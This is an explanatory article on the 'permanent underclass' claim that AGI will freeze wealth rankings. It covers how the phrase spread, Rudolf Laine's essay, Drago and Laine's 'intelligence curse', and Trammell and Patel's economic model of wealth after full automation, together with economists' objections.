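# The "permanent underclass" narrative: the claim that AGI will freeze wealth where it stands

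## What "the permanent underclass" claims and how the phrase spread

The "permanent underclass" is a Silicon Valley name for the people who, the theory goes, would be stuck at the bottom for good if artificial intelligence replaced human labor before they had enough capital. The trigger is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do for money. Tech workers mostly joke about "escaping the permanent underclass", but the joke implies that people should get rich in the next few years, before a cutoff after which nobody will build wealth by working or founding a company. Some of the people who repeat it are serious. A few writers have tried to develop the idea into an argument, including Rudolf Laine in a 2024 essay and Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 economic analysis, and the blogger Scott Alexander has written against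 it.

### The chain of premises

In this debate, capital means productive things other than human work (machines, data centers, software, buildings) and the money or shares that give a claim on them. Labor is the work people do for pay. The capital share of national income goes to owners, and the labor share goes to workers. Suppose a bakery has $100,000 left each year after paying for flour and power, and $60,000 of this goes to the bakers and $40,000 to the owner of the ovens. The capital share is then 40 percent. A baker who starts with nothing can save part of each paycheck and eventually buy an oven. According to the permanent-underclass theory, workers will lose this way of becoming owners.

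The reasoning has five steps:

1. AI, and later robots, come to do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Wages collapse, and income comes almost entirely from capital.
3. Property rights survive the change, so whoever owned the shares before still owns them after.
4. Nobody redistributes much, whether through taxes, private gifts or a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, with no condition of work).
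5. The wealth ranking at the cutoff therefore lasts.

Machines would make wages collapse by undercutting workers on price. No employer pays a baker more than it costs to rent a machine that bakes as well, so the machine's rent caps the wage. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the culture of the AI industry, gave the political scientist Rory Truex a similar explanation in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, saying that the wealthy rent superintelligent machines for less than a worker costs and get better work. Founders face the same competition. Small Concepts' *Random Thoughts on the Permanent Underclass meme* mainly argues that AI lets people exchange capital for intelligence, and that robots will let them exchange capital for labor. Anyone with money can then hire the talent that a poor founder used to bring.

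Sun's best-known statement of the claim appeared in The New York Times. In the passage reproduced in City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, she reports the belief that once machines can fully replace human labor, "we will get frozen in our current class positions", with the unemployable living on scraps of welfare. Even this bleak version includes some redistribution, so the premise that nobody redistributes can only mean that people without capital don't receive enough to start saving. A benefit that covers food and rent wouldn't change their place in the wealth ranking.

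Losing wages would not by itself make wealth ranks permanent. Someone with $1 million could still overtake someone with $10 million by investing better. A person with nothing, though, would depend on others giving up a share of their wealth. The advice to get rich first also assumes that capital bought before the cutoff will hold its value and that the law will keep protecting small owners as well as large ones. The slogan therefore combines four claims, and a reader can accept any one of them while doubting the rest: that labor loses its value, that wealth ranks freeze, that nobody redistributes, and that owning capital beforehand protects the owner.

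### How the phrase spread

Sun's Times essay, as summarized in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed on AI Raises Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* (2026), traces the rise of the word "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for workers whom automation had displaced. By the 1980s, politicians and writers arguing over welfare applied it to poor people, mostly in cities, whom they saw as living on benefits rather than working. People in tech now use the word in its 1960s sense again, though many of those afraid of joining the class earn six-figure salaries.

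No one has identified who first tied "permanent underclass" to AI. The phrase used to appear occasionally in online forums as shorthand for inequality in general, according to *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an article by Pulsar, a company that sells social-media analysis. During 2025, technologists and executives began using it for the economic effects of AI in conversation, internal emails and group chats. Most of that was private, so the first use may never be found. Sun told Truex in June 2026 that she had noticed the idea spreading over the previous year or so, which points to the same period.

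The deadline is easier to trace. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later became an investor, published a 165-page paper called "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". It claimed that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He based this on extending trendlines, and the abstract of a talk he gave that September, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), gives the figures. Computing power for training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and the efficiency of algorithms by about the same. Together that makes a factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. He also counted gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. By his reckoning, four years of such growth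 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4), and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

None of that arithmetic concerns wealth. Readers drew the economic conclusion themselves, and Aschenbrenner became its emblem even though Pulsar found no record of him using the phrase in public. In The New Yorker in 2025, the critic Kyle Chayka presented the permanent underclass to a general audience as a tech-industry obsession and credited Aschenbrenner's paper with much of the theory behind it. According to Pulsar, this article spread the phrase beyond Silicon Valley. On December 31, 2025, Jayden Clark's satirical account @creatine_cycle posted a New Year's greeting in which 2026 would be your year and 2027 would bring "welcome to the permanent underclass", a joke that depends on knowing Aschenbrenner's 2027 date.

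The word reached the top of the AI industry in January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI. According to Ojha's summary, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, one passage raises the prospect of an underclass of unemployed or badly paid people. Amodei worries that AI is moving from the bottom of the ability range to the top in every profession at once, so that it displaces people by general cognitive ability rather than occupation. In the meme, a person's fate depends on what they own, so a mediocre programmer with a large trust fund would be safe, even though the same person would be at risk in Amodei's account.

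Sun's essay, "The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night", followed on April 30, 2026, according to New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). Sun says in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that the essay is based on more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy people. She opens it by reporting that most people she knows in AI think the median person is "screwed". She also wrote that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario.

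Most of the objections were to the first premise, that AI replaces paid work. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that the work around it grows. Sun replied that the paradox implies more demand for software but leaves open whether people or AI will write it. She wrote that coding agents had already raised demand for senior engineers and reduced it for junior ones, and that two more years of progress might eliminate the senior jobs too. The economist Alex Imas has explored another possibility, that spending shifts toward care, coaching and other services where buyers want a human being. Sun thinks this idea has some merit, but when her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, she quit therapy and talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead. She adds that displaced workers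 moving into care jobs could push wages down there too. Her replies make a decent case for lost jobs and lower pay, but not for a class that nobody ever leaves. She doesn't claim otherwise, and says she has no clue about the very long term.

By May the phrase had reached national politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) used it in *Warren for TIME* on May 27, attributing it to tech executives, and again in a post on June 3. Warren treats the danger as real but disputes the premise that nobody will redistribute wealth. She argues that the law already rewards replacing people, because companies pay payroll tax on workers and get tax breaks for equipment. In response, she proposes taxing large fortunes and the energy that data centers use, raising taxes on capital gains, and spending the money on health care, education and a jobs guarantee.

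As the phrase spread, people began using it more loosely. Pulsar found people applying it to housing, as in a May 19, 2026 post about Americans who failed to lock in a mortgage below 3 percent before 2022. That version doesn't involve AI, but it keeps the idea of a cutoff date after which people can no longer get ahead. By August, people were joking about Aschenbrenner again, after his investment fund lost billions of dollars. Critics mostly blamed his use of borrowed money rather than the underlying idea. Still, the loss is relevant to the advice to buy AI assets early, since he had done so on a large scale.

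### What people say they do about it

Sun's strongest evidence is about where people choose to work. She told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that she had spoken with many young workers who sought jobs at AI labs because they feared being trapped in the underclass. A friend in a computer science PhD program at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early and join the labs, and that some had shaped their dissertations to help them get hired. Independent writers and policy advocates have also joined. The reason people give Sun is that only a "stake", meaning equity in a frontier AI company, will give a family any economic leverage later. She concedes that some of the appeal is simply money. The labs pay so well that many of these recruits might have joined without any theory about the end of wages, and nobody has separated the two motives.

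Founders cite the underclass to explain what the industry calls 996, a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Others spend money on AI tools. In *Escape the Permanent Underclass*, Michael Taylor (2026) writes that in February he was paying $200 a month for an AI coding tool and looking for ways to spend more. He had in mind a former Wall Street analyst who was running 22 sessions at once for $4,600 a month. A viral "Normie Handbook for Escaping the Permanent Underclass" told office workers to start automating their own workflows. A writer at The Argument replied that the tools change too fast for an early start to matter much, and that anyone worried about an underclass should go into politics.

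The phrase has also spread among cryptocurrency enthusiasts. In *AI Populism* (2026), a host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless called it "all too familiar" in his world, and Pulsar found crypto promoters using it as a sales line. Sun also loosely connects the idea to the appetite for gambling among people in their twenties. Speaking to Truex, she attributed crypto and sports betting to a general distrust of institutions and a sense that hard work no longer pays. Someone can feel both without ever having thought about AGI.

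All of this evidence comes from anecdotes and interviews, much of it off the record and a good deal of it from one reporter's circle. Nobody has measured how many people have changed their jobs, working hours or investments because of the idea.

### Status anxiety, or something more

The narrative can be read as the status anxiety of well-paid people. The personal-finance site Moneywise, covering a May 2026 post by the investor Deedy Das, admitted that it is hard to sympathize with someone on six figures who is dismayed at not making tens of millions. Sun had told The New Yorker that some tech workers cannot find a normal salary while others receive unprecedented pay. In that setting, a software engineer can feel poor compared with the neighbors. The joke fits this reading too. As Pulsar observes, people assign themselves to the permanent underclass and hardly ever anyone else, and by making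 the joke they show the awareness that is supposed to keep them out of it. When Sun's essay spread on Instagram, one common response was that America already has an underclass and the tech workers were late to notice.

Sun agrees that the phrase is hyperbole, an "edgy joke" that most people do not literally believe, though the programmer and writer swyx thinks many of those joking secretly mean it. Sun still takes the underlying belief seriously. She asked researchers at the leading labs, off the record, what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades, and almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Status anxiety does not explain that answer well, because the researchers have million-dollar salaries and were gloomy about a stranger's prospects.

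However, they expect mass job loss within a few years and more inequality by default. That supports the claim that labor will lose value, but it is little evidence that economic ranks will freeze or that governments will fail to act. Their forecast also relies heavily on programming. Sun told Truex that most people in AI overestimate how easily other jobs can be automated the way programming can, because programming is the only job many of them have had. Code has enormous amounts of public training data, its context is on the computer, and anyone can check whether it runs.

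## Rudolf Laine's essay and the intelligence curse

Mass job loss would not by itself freeze wealth ranks. Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, tried to fill in the steps between the two. He published "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" on December 28, 2024, before the "permanent underclass" meme took off, and also posted it as "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI". He was responding to people who had told him that money would stop mattering after AGI, which he thought was almost certainly wrong.

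### Why money would buy more than it does now

Laine starts by assuming labor-replacing AI, his term for AI that does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. He expects many separate actors to keep trading, so there would still be prices. Money would still determine who gets what, because even a very rich economy is finite.

Today it is easy to buy machines and buildings but hard to buy exceptional talent. Laine's main example is Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos started in 2000, two years before SpaceX. Bezos had $4.7 billion at the time, and Blue Origin was much better funded than SpaceX for most of its history. When Laine wrote, Blue Origin employed 11,000 people to SpaceX's 13,000, yet SpaceX was far ahead. Laine finds it hard to see what Bezos could have bought to prevent this. Talent is scarce, it takes talent to recognize it, and the best people often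 care more about a mission than a salary. Investors therefore give large sums to founders who have little besides ability.

Labor-replacing AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the computing power can run thousands of copies of a star AI, whereas hiring a star researcher adds only one. One copy's record holds for all the others, so buyers don't have to judge unproven strangers. The copies also compete on price and do dull work as readily as interesting work. Laine imagines venture capital funds having AI run hundreds of startups without looking for human founders.

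He then goes through the other routes by which people without money have risen. He expected human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to score. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because genius was rare, and a flood of AI-written ideologies would end that. Conquest hasn't been a way up since Napoleon, because a modern army needs an industrial base. He considers politics the route most likely to stay open, because voters probably want a human in the job and politicians write the rules. This matters more than Laine suggests, because a majority without capital could also use elections to vote itself a share of the wealth.

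Laine doubts that governments would choose to reduce inequality after AGI. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who concludes in *The Great Leveler* that every large reduction in inequality has followed total war, violent revolution, state collapse or plague. Deliberate political choice has hardly ever produced one. Laine thinks an AI race makes an exception less likely, because he expects governments to be courting the owners of capital. He allows for one possibility, a new political movement that grows quickly because nobody has a job and everyone has time for politics.

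If wealth stays unequal and nobody can work their way up, the people who had capital at the start keep their advantage permanently. Laine's best case is like Norway with AI in place of oil, but richer, more unequal and more static than any society before it. Everyone lives well, but ambition shrinks to local social games, and people are important only because of something they or a relative did before AGI. His example is a child explaining that an uncle was "technical staff at OpenAI". In a worse case, AI trillionaires form an aristocracy with almost unchecked power, and the underclass accepts this much as feudal peasants mostly accepted their lords. In the worst case, humanity dies out, perhaps slowly, because competition keeps rewarding whoever puts AI power ahead of human welfare.

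### The lesson Laine didn't intend

Laine later added a note at the top of the essay because many readers had taken "capital" to mean only money or thought he was mainly worried about inequality between people. He had meant factories and data centers too, and his main concern was humanity's collective position. He argued that once people's work no longer matters, institutions have less reason to care about them, and outsiders lose the ability to change society.

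He wasn't predicting poverty either, at least if growth is fast enough, because a person could belong to the permanent underclass and still be very comfortable by today's standards. By his arithmetic, American billionaires' wealth would have to double about 16 times before 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If that wealth doubled every three months, this would take four years.

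The misreading is easy to understand, because the essay agrees with the meme on a good deal. Both claim that work loses its value, that a cutoff follows, and that owning capital beforehand confers a lasting advantage. The uncle at OpenAI is more or less the plan of the young workers who told Sun they wanted a stake in a lab. Laine even concedes that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. But he wrote that he would be sad if anyone read the essay and took a job in quantitative finance, and slightly sad if someone gave up an ambitious project to build up safe personal wealth at Anthropic. He wanted readers to attempt something large while they still could. (Scott Alexander, replying on Astral Codex Ten, concentrated on the part about frozen wealth.)

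### How the intelligence curse works

Luke Drago took up a question in Laine's essay that readers had neglected, which was why states treat people well. *The Intelligence Curse*, a blog post he published soon afterwards, gave the problem its name. Unlike Laine, Drago also estimated when the cutoff would come. He thought the world would be locked into an outcome one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

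Drago and Laine then reworked their posts into a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The series begins with employers, which they expect to stop hiring juniors first, since this saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. A recession or a poor quarter would then give managers a reason to cut existing junior staff, and the cuts would move up the hierarchy as the AI improves. A few companies might end up with no human employees. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could delay this. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. His forecast is much less certain than the series' own statement that traditional white-collar work is unlikely to survive.

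In Drago and Laine's political argument, powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten the organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax gains revenue from spending on schools, roads, fair courts and a safety net that lets people take risks. If AI companies pay most of the taxes instead, that spending brings in no revenue. Drago and Laine give the example of teachers. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the state loses its financial reason to fund the school. Countries also compete with each other, so a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a universal basic income could fall behind one that doesn't.

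*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument and extends it from tax revenue to the security forces and the legal system. Governments also need people to staff these, and AI could do that work.

Both works point to rentier states, countries that get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Many of these countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil may run out, which gives it a reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving and would remove the need for those people.

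### The remedies

The series rejects the idea that any of this is inevitable and proposes a program under three verbs: avert, diffuse and democratize.

Averting means building defenses against AI-assisted disasters, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. These defenses matter for wages and wealth because a catastrophe, or the fear of one, would give governments a reason to put AI under the control of a few people. Drago and Laine regard that as the most likely way to trigger the curse.

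Diffusing means spreading AI widely and building tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. They want models that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge, and eventually AI agents that each work for one person and earn them an income. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that none of this keeps people necessary forever. In April 2025 they hoped that people working with AI would still outperform AI alone for at least a few years, long enough for many people to acquire a share of the new economy and for politics to adapt.

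Democratizing covers campaign finance reform, stricter anti-corruption rules, faster courts and legislatures, and plans for sharing AI wealth if most people's work loses its value. The series relies more on this part as human work matters less.

Drago and Laine want to prevent the forecast from coming true for anyone, whereas the meme accepts it and advises each person to get out in time. Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that a private escape would work. They argue that states provide services such as courts that protect property because productive citizens are worth having. If that incentive fades, a programmer with a modest number of AI shares has no guarantee that anyone will enforce their ownership.

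Their personal advice differs too. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago recommended taking career risks during the transition. He also co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that works on privacy-preserving AI, so he has a commercial stake in the diffusion remedy he advocates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against the Permanent Underclass* argued that people should either build "a raft for everyone" or stay out of AI altogether. The commenter counted campaigning for regulation and developing open models as building the raft, but not alignment work at the big labs.

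### Does the comparison with oil states hold?

Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold is that government revenue starts to look like a resource state's. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and the Congo are nearly the same by this measure, yet Norway has a national investment fund worth over $300,000 per person, and almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Most of that gap must be explained by something other than the source of the money.

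When *The Intelligence Curse* appeared on LessWrong, a reader made a similar complaint, arguing that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. The authors' reply quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that the origin of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, and the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Peru, where income from guano let the government abolish other taxes and put off building a competent administration. These are better cases than the Congo because they show the mechanism at work. But the quoted passage from Karl makes an important exception for countries that have done significant state building before the resource arrives.

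Norway fits that exception. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. The series itself reports this, along with a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies escaped the damage. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada also remained democratic while industrializing with the help of resource revenue, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They consider whether the political curse might exist only in certain periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, which is about American oil and gas rather than AI, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026) also finds that experience in Australia, Chile and Norway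 doesn't support the economic version of the curse, in which resources crowd out manufacturing.

So the history of oil states suggests that established democracies are more likely to escape than the word "curse" implies. But every country that escaped still needed its people. Most of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries. Good institutions can survive a windfall, but there is no example yet to show whether they survive when the state can do without its citizens' work.

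Oman is a harder case for both sides. The series borrows a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who set Oman beside Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, both were then ruled for decades by a single autocrat of their own, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The analogy's supporters sometimes miss this variation. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, names Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.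 That is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figure, which is far below the Middle East average.

### Whether states would still share

Oman's rulers shared the oil money with people whose work they hardly needed. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) makes a similar argument. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to become extreme after full automation unless governments step in, but they think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now have to let people keep much of what they earn, because otherwise fewer would work hard and start companies, but that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. If they are right, Scheidel's history may be a poor guide, since all of it comes from economies that ran on human effort. Trammell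 and Patel see one large obstacle to redistribution, since owners can move capital abroad to avoid a tax.

It is harder to say whether democracy would last. Trammell and Patel describe a theory that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to masses of workers who could organize. If so, workers would lose their political power along with their jobs. Trammell and Patel answer that people can also get power from being able to destroy things. For example, a disgruntled worker might threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. They want people to have only enough of this power to demand a say in laws and spending, and don't recommend blackmail. They compare the task to going to the gym, which people did to stay fit once physical work went away. They also dismiss as hopeless any plan to keep human labor permanently necessary, though Drago and Laine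 claim only to be buying time.

Before this argument appeared, Drago and Laine had discussed revolt as a way out of the curse and doubted it for three reasons. The state's underlying incentive to neglect people remains, a regime that gives in can later return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could let it detect and defeat almost any uprising. The last point is a serious problem for Trammell and Patel, who also raise the possibility of a robotic army that needs no popular support. The first part of Drago and Laine's program would make this problem worse, since defenses against engineered viruses also take away the disgruntled worker's threat. Trammell and Patel don't describe the political equivalent of a gym in any detail, so their case depends mostly on democracies using the vote while it still counts. Drago had similarly written in his first post that people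 in healthy democracies could vote their way out.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects more broadly that the meme treats law and institutions as subservient to capital. The meme does require an odd combination of courts strong enough to protect every shareholder's claim for generations and legislatures too weak to tax those shares. A share has value only because the law enforces it, and the law can also change its terms. Krier does recognize the dangers of state power. Drago and Laine cite a paper he co-wrote for the idea of an AGI-powered "Despotic Leviathan", and they thank him for conversations about their technical remedies.

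His complaint applies less well to the series. Drago and Laine accept that culture, government and institutions have a lot of inertia, and that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome. They claim that in the long run, states that adopt more competitive arrangements push out the others. In one of their examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread out again. On LessWrong, another reader objected that such pressures are slow and that an AI-assisted coup or propaganda campaign is a nearer danger. Drago and Laine agreed that selection is often slow, but said that calendar time may be the wrong measure when AI speeds everything up, and that coups and lobbying become easier once people have no economic role.

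The remaining disagreement is about speed and about the condition of institutions when the shock comes. Krugman (2026) argues that the America of the 1950s and 1960s, with its steeply progressive taxes and firm antitrust policy, would have coped with AI much better than today's America, where wealth and political influence are already very unequal. This supports Krier's view that institutions make a difference, but it also suggests that wealth has already weakened the ones he is counting on. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Drago and Laine call it the default.

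Most of these arguments assume that the people affected are citizens of a democracy with AI companies to tax. Laine pointed out that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, and that even a generous government would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. He feared something like a global caste system based on country of birth, with less immigration than today because rich countries would no longer need the workers. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* develops this worry, arguing that the better AI goes for the countries that build it, the more it threatens to disrupt the ones that don't.

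## Trammell and Patel's model of wealth after full automation

Laine and Drago both expect AI to move income from workers to owners, but neither calculates how far this would go or how it would affect individual fortunes. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast, address both questions in "Capital in the 22nd Century". They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In his account, the rich save more and earn better returns, so their share of capital grows. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right after full automation, which they define as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, without human labor.

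### Why capital accumulation used to help workers

If owners accumulate tools faster than the number of workers grows, each tool earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. A carpenter, for example, gets little use out of a third hammer. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who control the oases in a desert. One owner can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls.

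Economists call capital and labor gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily capital can stand in for labor, is below 1, and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Piketty's account of the past requires an elasticity above 1. Against him, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They add that capital's share of income in rich countries has long stayed between 20 and 40 percent, and that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input.

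Capable robots would change this because they could use the hammers themselves. Owners could then keep adding machines without running out of people to operate them.

### A worked example

A standard formula for an economy's output shows the difference:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). This example assumes that, under competition, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. If a is 1/3 and K and L both start at 1, output is 1 and the owners of capital receive a third of it. K then rises to 10 while everything else stays the same.

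| | Start, K = 1 | K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | K = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Capital share | 33% | 5% | 61% |
| Total income of owners | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.81 |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners with ten times as much capital earn about a fifth of what they did before, like the oasis owners. At an elasticity of 2, their income grows more than fivefold. The wage rises in this case too, by about 72 percent, because total income grows by more than enough to offset the drop in labor's share from 67 to 39 percent.

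Labor's share of income can therefore fall without wages falling, though the permanent-underclass story tends to treat the two as one event. Trammell and Patel say that people may keep working after full automation and that wages may even be very high in absolute terms.

### When wages could fall

In this formula, extra capital can never lower the wage. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for people, the wage would stay where it started. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because he includes inputs that investment can't expand, such as land. He also counts AGI as additional labor, so human workers compete with a rapidly growing workforce for a fixed amount of land.

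How far wages fall depends on land's share of income. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income. In a version of Barnett's model that uses this figure, multiplying labor and capital by 1,000 would lower wages by only about 29 percent, before counting improvements in technology. Barnett expects better technology to keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because innovation must eventually reach physical limits.

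Wages could fall much faster if AI workers multiplied before anyone built the factories and railroads to go with them. If labor receives 60 percent of income, a tenfold increase in labor with the same physical capital and technology would cut the wage by about 60 percent. The wage could fall below human subsistence, because AI workers need electricity rather than food. Barnett's odds of one in three by 2045 are his own guess about how these forces will balance. His estimate covers only wages, and he notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

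### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as ownership of the capital that earned it. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

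Wealth figures include houses, which make up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. Cheap houses don't help build robots or run data centers, so Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain much more from automation than houses do. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the public stock that American households own, and the bottom half hold 1 percent. From these figures they estimate a Gini coefficient for stocks of over 0.9. Ownership of private startups is even more concentrated.

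Trammell and Patel use a Gini coefficient of 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle after full automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 figure isn't a forecast from a fitted model, and it doesn't account for any redistribution by governments.

### Frozen ranks or wider gaps

Income inequality would settle at a fixed level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses. If one person has $10 million, another has $100,000, and both fortunes grow by 10 percent a year, the first person is still 100 times as rich as the second after 50 years, as the "permanent underclass" narrative predicts.

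Trammell and Patel think it more likely that the gaps keep growing. If the larger fortune grows by 12 percent a year and the smaller one by 10 percent, after 50 years the richer person has $2.9 billion and the poorer one has $11.7 million, a ratio of about 246 to 1. The poorer person is far better off than before but also much further behind.

Trammell and Patel give two reasons to expect wealth to grow unequally. Some people save more than others, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't reach. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings, and Trammell and Patel don't claim to know which tendency will be stronger. But they doubt that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

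People can change places even as inequality keeps widening, so ever wider inequality is a different prediction from frozen wealth. Someone with $1 million growing at 12 percent a year would overtake someone with $10 million growing at 10 percent after about 128 years. Trammell and Patel therefore expect nearly all wealth to end up with those among the initially rich who save the most and invest for the long run. A family that spends its fortune could hardly ever recover it.

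The argument also depends on two other assumptions holding for centuries. The blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that humans would have to remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their decisions when AI can outthink them.

### Objections from economists

According to a New Yorker passage reproduced in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*, most of the online criticism concerned the assumption that capital can perfectly replace labor. Trammell and Patel don't need an assumption that strong, because the capital share approaches 100 percent if the elasticity of substitution exceeds 1 and capital keeps growing without limit relative to labor.

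In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital would keep growing. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss in value plus what savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, so it might lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers want another 3 percent, the next machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist.

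In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra machine falls as capital accumulates but never drops below about 11 percent. If investors need less than that, they keep building forever and labor's share goes to zero. If they need 15 percent, they stop when there is about 33 times as much capital as at the start, and the capital share settles at 74 percent. Albrecht expects the economy to spend a long time in an intermediate state like this, and says he has no idea how it ends. His objection challenges the claim that workers' share must vanish, but he finds it plausible that the capital share will rise a long way, which is less comforting for people without capital.

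He also argues that capital taxes, which Trammell and Patel propose as a remedy, would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to a tax by building fewer machines until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. In the same example, a tax of about 17 percent on the gross return to capital would reduce the final capital stock from 33 times its starting level to 10 times. Wages would end up a third lower than without the tax, and giving workers all the revenue would make up only about half their loss. That result depends on savers refusing to accept any lower return. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth, and would do so more than it does today, but they consider the tradeoff worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

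Other critics think labor will remain a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel agree that if some important work still needed people, demand for those people would soar and labor's share of income might rise. They doubt this could last, because if a machine that replaces a worker can be built at any price, ever-rising wages will eventually make building one profitable. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for machines being able to automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058.

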